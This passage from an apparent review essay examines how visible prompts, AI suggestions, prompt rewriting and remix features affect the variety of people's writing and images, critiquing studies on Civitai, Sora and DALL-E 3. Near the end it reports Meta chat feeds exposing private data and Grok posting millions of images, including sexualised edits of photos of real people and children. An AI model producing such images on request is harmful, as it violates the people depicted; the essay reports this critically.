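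Users also liked to share what they found, and took pride in being the first to get a model to do something. Visible prompts make a discovery easier to share, but it also stops being distinctive sooner. A word like "intricate" becomes as ordinary as "detailed" once a hundred people have copied it. In the survey, 75% asked for a way to copy and remix images and 76% for a guide to building prompts, which suggests that many users also wanted to build on existing work.

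Chang and colleagues spoke only once to each of the 11 enthusiasts, all at one company. Their accounts illustrate how people try to be original, but not whether the results stayed distinctive as others took up their methods.

### Repetition on Civitai

Civitai is a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, often showing each picture's prompt and number of likes. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) collected the records of 6.5 million images posted there between October 2023 and April 2024. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) used more than six million prompts from these records to study how wording changed over the seven months.

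| | October 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Users posting images | 8,320 | 21,129 |
| Prompts | 356,368 | 1,716,634 |
| Prompts that exactly repeat another from that month | 40% | 55% |
| Prompts containing "hair" | 74% | 93% |
| Images rated above PG-13 | 55% | 73% |

The researchers describe exact repetition as steady at 40 to 50%, but the percentages in the table, calculated from their monthly totals, rise. A repeated prompt isn't necessarily copied from someone else, since a user who posts four pictures from one prompt adds three repeats.

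To study wording more closely, the researchers removed exact repeats and calculated the effective number of words,

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_w p_w \ln p_w\right)$$

where $p_w$ is word $w$'s share of all the words in the month's prompts. If people use four words equally often, $N$ is 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the text and the others 1% each, $N$ is about 1.2. On Civitai, it fell from about 3,500 in early 2024 to below 2,000 in April.

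Much of that fall may be due to a single new model. Pony Diffusion XL came out in January 2024, and its users add fixed tags such as "score_9" to ask for high quality. A string of these tags appeared in 40% of February's prompts and in none before. If prompts average 20 words, the effective number of words is 3,500, and 40% of prompts gain four fixed tags, the tags alone would cut the effective number to about 2,800. That drop is roughly half of the fall on Civitai.

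De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also looked for near-duplicates, which they describe as prompts that share at least 16 of their first 20 words. These made up around 70% of each month's prompts until January and more than 83% in April. The exact levels are doubtful because the figure for all seven months combined is 67%, lower than for any single month.

Near-duplicates also include one person's successive edits. The third-largest group, built around a stock description of a portrait, contains 34,786 prompts from only 928 users, so at least 97% of the prompts came from someone who had already used the formula. The largest group contains prompts from 9,003 users, so some formulas are widespread, but people could have learned them from a guide or a model's instructions as easily as from each other's images.

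### Similar words and similar pictures

The researchers measured visual diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a collection contains. The score generally rose until February and then fell. Images were more varied when the effective number of words was higher (correlation 0.52, p = 0.005).

That p-value corresponds to 28 data points, presumably seven months for each of three groups of users and for everyone combined. Those points aren't independent, because the combined figures include the three groups and a popular new model could affect all four series in the same month. The evidence for a link over time is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests.

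In a more direct comparison of images within groups of similar prompts, groups with at least 16 of 20 words in common produced more uniform images than groups with 10 to 15. Similarity of wording correlated with similarity of images at 0.33, so wording accounts for about 11% of the variation. Similarity of meaning had a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.43, or about 18% of the variation. Some link is expected because the models work from the text, but these correlations don't show where the text came from.

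The same researchers had found a similar pattern in a different collection. *Patterns of Creativity* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2024) measured the originality of a prompt by how rare its words were in the collection, and compared 975 portraits from the most original prompts with 975 from the least original. The portraits from the most original prompts were more spread out, with an average distance of 6.75 from the centre of a cluster of images, compared with 5.42 for the others. But the originality formula gives longer prompts higher scores, so the extra variety may come partly from extra detail.

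### What gets likes, and how the content changed

*Patterns of Creativity* also uses about 200,000 Civitai images to predict likes from what their prompts contain. With other features held constant, a female subject was associated with about 4.4 more likes, unusual angles or a subject who engages the viewer with 3.7, fantasy elements with 3.3, and flattering adjectives with 3.2. Some sexual content also predicted more likes. Original wording was a weaker predictor than any of these features. On Artbreeder, by contrast, more unusual images got slightly more likes, although there the researchers measured the images rather than the prompts.

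The Civitai figures may be unreliable. The model reportedly explains 83% of the variation in likes, which is surprisingly high given that it leaves out how long an image had been online, how many followers its creator had, and where the site displayed it. The reported standard errors and p-values are also inconsistent. The largest coefficient is about 150 times its standard error, which would make its p-value practically zero, but the reported p-value is 0.0026.

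De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic suggest that well-liked images get more exposure and then set trends. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. One could check whether the use of words from one week's most-liked images grew more the next week than the use of words from equally recent images with few likes.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined the records of 40 million images on Civitai. The share that the site classed as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Wagner and Cetinic see a self-reinforcing process in which some kinds of content become increasingly normal. They also note that automatic classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men, so part of the rise could reflect an increase in pictures of women.

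### What the Civitai records can't show

The Civitai findings are all observational. Nobody randomly assigned users to see or not see prompts, and several other changes could have produced the same pattern.

The number of people posting each month grew two and a half times in seven months, and newcomers were the largest group throughout. They may have relied on stock phrases regardless of where they learned them. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic repeated their analysis of wording with equal-sized samples from each month, which controls for the growing number of prompts but not for changes in who wrote them. Civitai also has looser content rules than many services, so it may have attracted people who couldn't make adult images elsewhere. Pony Diffusion was particularly good at such images, so its release could have changed the site's content and vocabulary at the same time.

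The drop in visual diversity after February was clearest among users who seldom or never resubmitted a prompt. Users repeating their own prompts is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though these users could still have been copying phrases from others. Researchers could also track people who posted in all seven months and kept using the same model. If their wording also converged, newcomers and new models couldn't fully explain the drop.

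To isolate the effect of visible prompts, an experiment would have to divide users into separate communities, each with its own feed, and show prompts in only some of them. If everyone shared one feed, users who couldn't see prompts would still see imitations made by those who could. Each community would need the same models and starting images, and a similar mix of newcomers and experienced users. The experiment would also have to switch like counts on and off independently of prompts, because a popular image can inspire imitations even when its prompt is hidden.

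A remix button that loads the prompt also reveals it, so worlds with hidden prompts would need a button that carries over only the image, or no button at all. To distinguish learning from copying, the researchers could finish by asking everyone to write prompts for a new subject with no examples on the screen. Only people who had learned something should still do better.

### Arguments over remixing on Sora

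Easy copying also raises the question of who deserves credit. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) analysed 254 comments under 41 videos on Sora, an AI video platform that OpenAI has since closed. Many commenters asked creators how they had made their videos and what prompts they had used. Others advised creators to keep their prompts secret or sell them.

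Sora encouraged remixing, but some users treated it as theft. "That's my exact prompt!" one complained. Others objected only to missing credit: "Tag me if you remix, don't pretend it's yours." A remix button can add that credit automatically, but it can't settle a dispute between two people who typed the same prompt, since one may have copied the other or both may have had the same idea.

Shen and colleagues argue that prompts matter more for video than for text, because people can rewrite a generated paragraph by hand but can't easily alter a generated scene. They propose letting users remix a video without seeing its prompt, with credit or payment going to the original creator. This would hide the prompt's wording, but novices couldn't learn from it, and people could still watch the video and describe it in a new prompt.

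The study can't show how common these opinions were because the researchers chose videos with at least ten comments, left out very short comments, and didn't count how many people took each side. People who watched or remixed without commenting may not have cared much about credit.

### Meta's three-day remix option

In July 2026, Meta extended remixing to the photos of people who had never posted on a generation platform. *Meta's new AI option allows remixes of public IG posts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta's new image generator, Muse Image, could import pictures from public Instagram profiles. In its 7 July announcement, quoted in SunStar's *Meta uses your Instagram photos to train AI* (2026), Meta told users they could mention an account in a prompt and have Meta AI build a picture from that account's public photos.

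Meta's Muse Image included public Instagram accounts by default. FOX 5 NY's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026) reported that private accounts and users under 18 were excluded. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026), account holders were not notified when someone used their photos. An Instagram user might therefore never find out that a picture of them existed, whereas an uncredited creator on Sora might at least come across the remix in the same app.

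Opting out also had limited effect. MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) reported that switching off the setting didn't delete AI images people had already made, and that Meta was still rolling out the setting. Some photos may therefore have been available for remixing before the account holders could opt out.

Meta removed the option on 10 July, three days after launch. According to PhotoWorkout (2026), Meta said the rollout had "missed the mark" after objections from creators, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the talent agency CAA. The objections were enough to change Meta's decision, but the reversal doesn't show how many Instagram users would have agreed to remixing if Meta had asked them first.

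## Suggestions, first drafts and pre-set options inside the tool

Users who never look at the feed can still make similar things, because the tool gives them all the same starting point. Suppose 10% of the people who ask for a lighthouse would choose a stormy sky on their own. If the tool suggests a storm to everyone and a third of the others accept, storms appear in 40% of the pictures. Although nobody copied anyone else and most people ignored the suggestion, the chance that two randomly picked pictures both have a storm rises from 1% to 16%.

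Most experiments on such suggestions use writing rather than pictures, but the steps are much the same: someone has an idea, someone makes a first version, and someone decides what to keep.

### Suggestions at the cursor

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, an assistant based on GPT-3 suggested a continuation at the cursor. The researchers had instructed the assistant to favour social media for some writers and criticise it for others. In the interviews, they replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

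Many writers treated the suggestions as the default way to continue. Some accepted a sentence merely because it didn't contradict what they were going to write. One person who had planned to be mostly positive accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The suggestions appeared during pauses, when people work out what to write next, so they often arrived before the writer had an idea of their own to compare them with. Others wrote rebuttals to suggestions they disagreed with, but their subject still came from the tool.

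The writers generally felt in control because they could delete or edit anything. But they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered, and it offered only one side of the argument.

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a larger set of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar assistant. In 462 of those sessions, people wrote without an assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people without one, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it as people who saw none, and 1.65 times the odds of covering it in the text they typed themselves.

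The odds probably overstate the influence of the suggestions. The assistant based its suggestions partly on what the writer had already typed, so someone who began by writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about addiction. The differences between the groups are better evidence because they don't depend on what each person typed first.

The suggestions also took time to read. People with an assistant accepted an average of 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds per session. The researchers estimate that the pauses of people without an assistant would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds, so at least some of the time saved on typing seems to have gone into evaluating the suggestions.

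A less one-sided assistant would presumably push writers less strongly in one direction. But it would still have to suggest something at each pause, and people who pause at similar points would often see similar suggestions.

### A full answer or an outline

People can take something from a suggestion without copying it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried to measure this with 47 people, who read a short story by O. Henry and then did one analytical and one creative writing task. Each person got an AI suggestion for only one task, and everyone who got one for a given task saw the same suggestion.

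Any two responses to the same story share some words, so the researchers also compared the suggestion with responses by people who hadn't seen it. In the analytical task, the suggestion was a complete answer. Of all the distinct words in the suggestion and a participant's response, 12.8% appeared in both texts when the participant had seen the suggestion, compared with 10.4% when they hadn't. In the creative task, the suggestion was a bulleted outline, and the figures were 8.7% and 8.2%, which was not a significant difference.

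Welzel and Vincent suggest that an outline leaves the writer more freedom. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the task along with the form of help, so it can't separate their effects. Shared words are also a poor measure of an outline's influence, because writers can follow the same outline in their own words. Of the 37 people who reported using the suggestion, 22 mentioned getting direction from it and only 10 mentioned its wording. A separate measure based on meaning showed no significant effect in either task, although the groups were small.

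The researchers also built an editor with bars that show, as someone writes, how closely the text resembles any AI output they have pasted in. They tried it with four students. One tried to lower the bars, while another concluded from them that they could rely on the AI more. Showing people how much they have borrowed may therefore make them more deliberate without making their work more original.

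### Deciding on suggestions one at a time

Many writing tools return a list of changes and offer to make them all. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested two ways to make users more selective. Students in a data science course wrote short research proposals, and GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for revising theirs. The researchers had designed four of the suggestions to be flawed. For example, one recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references.

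| What students had to do | Students | Accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Choose all, none or some | 62 | 32% |
| Accept or reject each suggestion | 65 | 31% |
| Accept or reject each one and write a reason | 64 | 16% |

Separate decisions alone made almost no difference to how many students accepted everything, but with groups of this size, the true reduction could have been as large as about 18 percentage points. The drop from 31% to 16% is also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

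The evidence is clearer for the individual suggestions. Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only accepted or rejected each one. They also accepted more of the sound suggestions, 86% compared with 81%. Saving effort doesn't explain why they rejected more flawed suggestions, because they didn't reject more of the sound ones and had to give a reason for each rejection too.

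Many of the reasons were thin, such as "it's reasonable", and students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Among students who didn't accept everything, decisions also took longer with written reasons, at a median of 297 seconds compared with 121 without. Students in a class have to put up with the delay, but someone making pictures for fun could close the app.

Tao and colleagues didn't measure how similar the proposals became. Better judgement doesn't necessarily preserve variety, because if everyone rejects the same four bad suggestions and accepts the same four good ones, their proposals will still change in the same ways.

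### Who supplies the ideas and who writes

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing creative work between people and AI. The study split the work into three steps: supplying ideas, drafting, and producing the final version. People did all three steps alone in one arrangement, and an AI did some or all of them in five others. The researchers tested each of those five with a single model and with a mixture of models, for a total of eleven settings.

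The single model was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The mixture drew on five models and gave them different personas, such as a fan of crime novels in Washington. Four tasks asked for a creative scientific hypothesis, and four asked for a story of three to five sentences containing three given words. The researchers collected about 50 final outputs for each task in each setting, or roughly 4,400 in total. When the AI did everything, they used its outputs directly, as if users had copied them.

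Diversity here means the average difference in meaning between outputs. With a single model, it generally fell as more people used the AI, and it fell most when users copied the result. One task asked why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. The examples from people include an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud, and aliens draining the stars' energy. All three examples from the AI involve dark matter drifting across the galaxy. The AI's answers are imaginative individually, and human raters generally gave higher quality scores when more of the work came from the AI.

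Variety depended heavily on who wrote the final version. When the single model supplied ideas and people did the writing, the hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the model did the writing, both hypotheses and stories were less varied. People can apparently develop the same idea in different ways, while a model tends to produce similar text even from different ideas.

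In a separate check on two of the hypothesis tasks, three people sorted sets of twenty answers into groups that expressed much the same hypothesis. Answers by people working alone fell into 7.5 groups on average, and answers copied from a single model (GPT-5.4 in this check) fell into only 1.8. When people wrote their own answers after seeing that model's ideas, there were 7.7 groups. These people saw the ideas only once, so the variety didn't depend on being able to ask for more.

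### One model or several

Replacing the single model with the mixture helped most when the AI wrote the final version. The table shows how much diversity changes if everyone uses the tool, as a fraction of the diversity of people working alone.

| Ideas | Draft | Final version | Change for hypotheses | Change for stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | AI | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| User | User | AI | +0.14 | +0.18 |
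| User | AI | AI | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| AI | AI | User | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI | User | User | −0.02 | +0.08 |

The story results in the second and third rows are identical to three decimal places, including the separate contributions of personas and models, so one row may contain a copying error. Such an error wouldn't change the overall pattern.

Much of the gain came from the personas. For copied hypotheses, giving the original Qwen model different personas raised diversity by 0.24, and adding the other four models raised it by another 0.20. A service with only one model could therefore get some of this gain by varying its hidden instructions from user to user. In the sorting check, a mixture of ten other models with personas produced 7.2 groups out of twenty copied answers, nearly as many as people produced alone.

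### How variety changes as more people use the tool

A new tool usually spreads gradually, so some people have its help while others work without it. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the diversity of everyone's output when a fraction $x$ of people use the AI:

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_C + 2x(1-x) D_{HC}$$

Here $D_H$ is the diversity of outputs by people working alone, $D_C$ is the diversity of outputs made with the AI, and $D_{HC}$ is the average difference between an output from each group. The formula follows from picking two outputs at random. Both come from people working alone with probability $(1-x)^2$, both come from AI users with probability $x^2$, and one comes from each group with probability $2x(1-x)$.

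Suppose $D_H$ is 0.60, $D_C$ is 0.40 and $D_{HC}$ is 0.70. AI users' outputs are then more alike than those of people working alone, and the two sets of outputs are also quite different from each other.

| Share using the AI | Both alone | Both with AI | One of each | Total diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 25% | 0.3375 | 0.025 | 0.2625 | 0.625 |
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.350 | 0.600 |
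| 100% | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |

Diversity rises at first because the AI users add something new to the pool. It peaks when a quarter of people use the AI and returns to its starting level when half do. It then falls by a third as the other half start using it. Diversity rises early on like this whenever $D_{HC}$ is larger than $D_H$. Several of the researchers' own curves for the mixture of models also peaked at partial use.

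An operator who gave such a tool to half of all users and measured the diversity of everyone's output together would find no change. Measuring the two halves separately would show lower diversity among users with the tool (0.40) than among the rest (0.60).

Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by assigning people to work with or without the AI and then mixing the results in different proportions. In practice, people choose whether to use AI, and those who accept its help may write differently from those who decline it.

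The researchers therefore ran a smaller study with the hypothesis tasks, in which three groups of 50 people could accept or refuse the AI's help. Each group was offered a different kind of help, and 50%, 53% and 67% accepted it. With the diversity of people working alone set to 1, the groups' diversity was 0.84, 0.94 and 1.05, close to the predicted 0.83, 0.91 and 1.04. Quality was lower than predicted in all three groups, so giving people the choice did affect quality.

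The formula also treats $D_H$ as fixed. If people who decline the tool see what its users publish, their work may change too, which could shift the 0.60 in the example.

Nguyen and colleagues also modelled each AI user's output as coming from the AI with probability $\lambda$ and from a person working alone otherwise. If a share $x$ of people use the AI, a random output comes from it with probability $\lambda x$. In this model, a tool that contributes 20% of everyone's output has the same effect on diversity as one that 20% of people copy completely. A pre-set style that slightly changes everybody's pictures could therefore affect diversity as much as a powerful feature that few people use, though the researchers tested only text.

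They fitted a version of this model to nine arrangements at a time and predicted the tenth. The average error was 0.016, compared with 0.031 when they used only the number of adopters. The model predicts new arrangements of the same tasks well, but it may do worse on different tasks.

### One person in a chain of AI steps

When an AI does a task in several steps, a user may take part in only one. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested at which step human involvement makes the most difference. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. People alone produced some of the stories, and copies of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, produced others. For the rest, people took a single role and the AI did everything else.

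Stories from chains of people had an average diversity of 0.53, compared with 0.19 for stories from chains of AI. Independent raters rated the AI stories more creative on average, at 5.10 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.35 for the human stories.

With one human role, the diversity of the final stories depended on what people did. It was 0.40 when they revised, 0.36 when they planned, 0.28 when they wrote the draft, and 0.21 when they only reviewed. (The article prints the 0.40 under reviewing, but the same passage reports that reviewing came last, so it must belong to revising.)

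The two best roles, reviser and planner, seem to work for different reasons. A human reviser works last, so no later step can undo the changes. A human planner works first, but the plan sets the characters and events, and the AI tended to keep what was already in a story. In the all-AI chains, the AI mostly reworded and elaborated, while people more often removed or transformed parts of the plot. Reviewers could only comment, and their comments did little to diversify the AI's revisions.

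Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best compromise because they found that human revision reduced creativity, but the evidence for that reduction is limited. Stories with human revisers had the lowest average creativity of the four mixed arrangements, at 4.54, but after correction for multiple comparisons they didn't differ significantly from the other three or from the all-AI stories. Each arrangement had only 22 to 24 complete chains, divided among four story prompts.

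Li and colleagues found less variety when people planned and the AI wrote than when people worked alone, and Nguyen and colleagues found the same when people supplied ideas and the AI wrote. The experiments differ in how much variety the human contribution at the start could preserve. Li and colleagues required plans of at least 60 words, which probably constrained the AI more than a few ideas for a one-sentence hypothesis would. On an image platform, a user who types "lighthouse" supplies less of a plan than one who describes the whole scene.

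### Rewards for originality and time to revise

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, argue that many earlier experiments exaggerate how much AI help makes people's work more alike, because participants had little reason to be original and could use the AI in only one way.

In two randomised trials, half of the participants could converse freely with an AI assistant, GPT-5 mini, while they wrote, and the other half had no assistant. In the first trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Within each half, some could earn a bonus for originality and the others for technical quality.

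Most people with the assistant asked it for a complete draft, and these first drafts were very similar. Many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. Across seven measures of meaning and style, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the finished texts were.

People edited the drafts, asked for new ones, or wrote their own versions. Their texts became steadily less alike over the session, recovering much but not all of the lost diversity. In 19 of 28 comparisons, finished texts by people who had the assistant were still significantly more alike than texts by people who didn't. Jo and Raghavan didn't randomly vary how long people worked, so we can't tell from the trial whether more time would have closed the gap.

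In the larger trial, the reward for originality also made sales pitches from people with the assistant significantly more varied on six of the seven measures. The effect on stories was usually in the same direction but not significant. People with both the assistant and the reward still produced less varied work than people writing alone.

In the sales-pitch trial, people rewarded for originality wrote about as many prompts as people rewarded for quality, but copied less of the assistant's text. For the typical person in the originality group, 67% of the three-word sequences in the finished pitch came from the assistant, compared with 87% in the quality group. Another AI model rated the originality group's pitches somewhat lower on technical quality. Even among pitches with the same quality score, those written for the originality reward were more varied.

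The two rewards differed in how competitive they were, as well as in their stated goal. People rewarded for originality read that they were competing against thousands of entries for a few bonuses, while everyone rewarded for technical quality could earn a bonus by meeting the standard. The competition may have encouraged people to stand out, even without the word "originality".

So how much AI help reduces variety depends on the conditions. Jo and Raghavan show that the loss shrinks when people have time to revise and a reason to be different. It can also disappear entirely, as it did when people wrote hypotheses from a model's ideas. But a platform can also give people a reason to be similar. In Gautheron and colleagues' pixel-drawing experiment, for example, participants aimed to make images that others would choose.

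More experience with AI didn't seem to lead people to copy less of the assistant's text either. In both trials, those who copied more reported more experience with such tools. This is only a correlation, and they may have cared more about speed or polish than about being distinctive.

### Silent changes to a prompt

Users could see and reject all the suggestions described so far. A tool can also change a user's request without showing them the change. When OpenAI released its image model DALL-E 3 in 2023, the standard interface for developers first sent each prompt to GPT-4, which rewrote it, usually with extra detail.

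In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this rewriting in December 2023. They showed each of 1,893 people a target image and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with the rewriting on, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. Participants did not know that the system might change their words.

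People using DALL-E 3 with little prompt rewriting got closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of this improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts once they saw what the newer model could do.

When GPT-4 rewrote users' prompts, DALL-E 3 lost 58% of its advantage. The true loss may have been larger, because the hidden instruction didn't prevent all rewriting in the comparison group. The rewriting probably hurt because GPT-4 received the prompt but not the target image, so it had to guess which details to add. It may also have made it harder to learn from mistakes, because if a user changes one word and the system changes ten others, the user can't tell which change improved the picture.

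The task favoured people who knew exactly what they wanted. Someone who types "lighthouse" with no particular picture in mind might welcome added detail. But if the same model adds the same kind of detail to thousands of short prompts, the pictures may become alike in ways that nobody chose. Jahani and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured only how close each image was to its target. Visible pre-set options, such as Midjourney's stylization setting, could have a similar effect on anyone who leaves them unchanged, but users can at least see and change them.

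### Suggested edits that learn from clicks

Suggestions can also appear after a picture is finished. *What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests further edits to users of Qwen App, Alibaba's AI assistant. A model writes about six suggestions based on the latest picture and request, and the app shows three of them at random. If Ruth had made her lighthouse in Qwen App, she might have seen "make it night", "add a boat" and "turn it into an oil painting". Clicking one would have started a new edit and could also have helped train the model that writes later suggestions.

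Ruth might click the top suggestion only because she didn't read the others. To reduce this position bias, the researchers compare a clicked suggestion only with the unclicked ones above it, which she probably saw. If she clicks the oil painting in third place, the system records that she preferred it to the night scene and the boat. It records one preference if she clicks the boat in second place, and none if she clicks the night scene at the top.

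From 173,071 such pairs, the researchers trained a second model to give each suggestion a score $r$. The chance that a user prefers suggestion A to suggestion B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means 73%. The suggestion-writing model was then trained to produce suggestions with high scores, along with other goals such as keeping the six suggestions short and varied.

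Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is incomplete. Under their rule, a suggestion at the top can lose a comparison but can never win one. This disadvantage averages out if the order on the screen is random. If the three suggestions stay in the order the model wrote them, those it tends to write first will get scores that are too low.

Training on clicks also rewards suggestions that sound appealing, whether or not they make sense. After this training, 3.7% of suggestions didn't fit the picture, up from 3.0% before. Some, for example, asked to change an object that wasn't there or to do something already done. When the researchers added a check during training that compares each suggestion with the picture, the share fell to 0.9%.

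A 14-day randomized test with millions of users compared the complete system with the previous one, which relied on written instructions to a model. Users of the complete system clicked suggestions 33% more often and had 40% more conversation turns. They also took images out of the app at a 16% higher rate, so the longer conversations probably weren't just a sign of frustration. Because the test replaced the whole system at once, it can't show how much of the increase came from learning from clicks.

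Suggestions clearly affect what people do next, but the study doesn't show whether they make people's pictures more alike. Training on clicks could have that effect, because users can click only on what the model offers, and the model then learns to offer more of what they clicked. Showing three of the six suggestions at random lets less popular ones appear, but only if the model wrote them. The system's builders also limited its range at the start with a table of 61 kinds of edit and which ones could follow which.

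The reward for variety applies only within one user's list. Six suggestions for Ruth's lighthouse could differ greatly and still be the same six that everyone else with a lighthouse gets. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues would have had to compare different users' edited pictures, with and without the suggestions.

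## When a user's own requests are visible to others

People may ask for different things when they know others can see their requests. For example, someone whose image service publishes her pictures and requests by default may type something safer than she would in private. Other users who see her requests in the feed may also try things they hadn't known the service could do.

Most public feeds both publish a user's requests and show that user other people's. An experiment could separate the two effects by publishing some users' requests without showing them anyone else's, and by showing other users a feed while keeping their own requests private. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, so the evidence comes from a small study of co-writers and several public failures.

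### Prompting while a partner watches

Joshi and Yeh (2026), in *Show Me Your Prompts!*, asked eight pairs of people who knew each other to write persuasive essays in a shared online document. The partners brainstormed together, and then each wrote a paragraph for about four minutes while the other watched. To use the AI, the writer selected some text and typed a prompt beside it. Each pair tried four levels of visibility:

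| Level | What the partner saw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the new text |
| Placeholder | A note that AI had generated the passage, after the writer accepted it |
| Details | The prompt and the original text, after the writer accepted the result |
| Everything | The prompt as the writer typed it, and then the AI's response |

Participants ranked "details" first overall, followed by "everything", "placeholder" and "nothing". All 16 put "details" in their top two and "nothing" in their bottom two. They liked being able to follow their partner's thinking and see which passages needed checking.

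Participants most wanted to hide the drafting of their prompts. Half said they felt uncomfortable sharing their prompts, especially live, and six worried that their partner would think the prompts were poor. They feared that short or careless prompts would make them look lazy or stupid, although only one person admitted to judging a partner's prompts. Five considered prompting a private activity. Showing prompts only after the writers had accepted the results gave them a chance to fix their mistakes first.

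Participants were less satisfied with the frequency of live updates when they were writing than when they were observing. One participant enjoyed watching a partner's thought process in real time, "but not if they can see mine".

The evidence that an audience changed what people asked for is weak. Some participants said they took more care over prompts that their partner could see. One participant borrowed a partner's idea for a prompt, while another complained that seeing a partner's prompt "hijacked my own thought process". These are self-reports, and Joshi and Yeh don't compare the prompts written at each level. Ratings of comfort didn't differ significantly either, though with 16 people the study could easily have missed a difference.

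Five participants said they might feel less comfortable sharing prompts when there was a power difference, such as with a supervisor. Sharing them in a feed full of strangers is even less like working with a friend.

### Publishing private chats by mistake

Users won't change their requests for an audience they don't know about. Meta launched its AI app in April 2025 with a public feed called Discover, where users could see and remix each other's prompts. Meta said nothing would appear there unless the user chose to post it. But according to Thurrott, a technology news site, people posted medical and tax records, home addresses and confessions of affairs, apparently without realising that everyone could see them.

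To post a chat, a user pressed a share button and then confirmed. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* reported that one person added "keep this private" to posts that were already public. The security expert Rachel Tobac explained that people don't expect a chatbot to put their prompts in a social feed, because other chatbots don't work that way. In its petition for a redesign, *Meta* (2025), the Mozilla Foundation also blamed the lack of clear icons and familiar cues. A user could reasonably have thought "share" meant sending the chat to a friend.

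In June 2025, Meta added a warning to the button that posted a chat: "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone." The message also advised against sharing sensitive information, but it seemed to appear only the first time someone shared. Around the same time, the feed began to show mostly AI-generated images and video instead of text chats. Meta may have changed what the feed displayed, so this shift doesn't show that the warning worked. In July, the Mozilla Foundation wrote that Meta had also briefly shown a mandatory warning screen.

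On 3 August, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (Willison, 2025) compared the feed, which was still on the app's opening screen, with an option that OpenAI had just withdrawn. When ChatGPT users created a link to a chat, they also saw an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note that ticking it allowed the chat to appear in web searches. People ticked it, and very private conversations turned up on Google. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the option a short-lived experiment to help people find useful conversations, and said it had created too many opportunities for accidental sharing.

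Willison argues that to understand that box, a user had to know how search engines index pages and how a link known only to its recipients differs from a searchable page. The option was also unusual, since few people who want to send a chat to a friend also want it on Google, so users might have assumed that its label couldn't be literally true.

By August, Meta's menu told users more clearly that anyone could see a conversation posted to the feed. Willison praises this wording, which Meta may have updated after the mistakes, but still considers Meta's feature worse than ChatGPT's. Among millions of users, some will press any button without reading it. Meta also showed the posted conversations to people who simply opened the app, whereas people had to search for ChatGPT conversations to find them.

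Both services kept chats private by default, so a private default doesn't prevent every mistake. It is unknown how common the mistakes were, because journalists picked out the most embarrassing posts and some people may have published personal conversations on purpose.

### Public image requests on X

On the social network X, people can publicly ask for images from Grok, a chatbot made by xAI that has its own account there. A user can reply to someone's photo, mention Grok's account and ask for an edit, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) contrasts this with older ways of making sexualised fakes, where someone had to find a specialised tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the fake in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a single reply could get the fake both made and published.

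In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok to sexualise photos of real people, including children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

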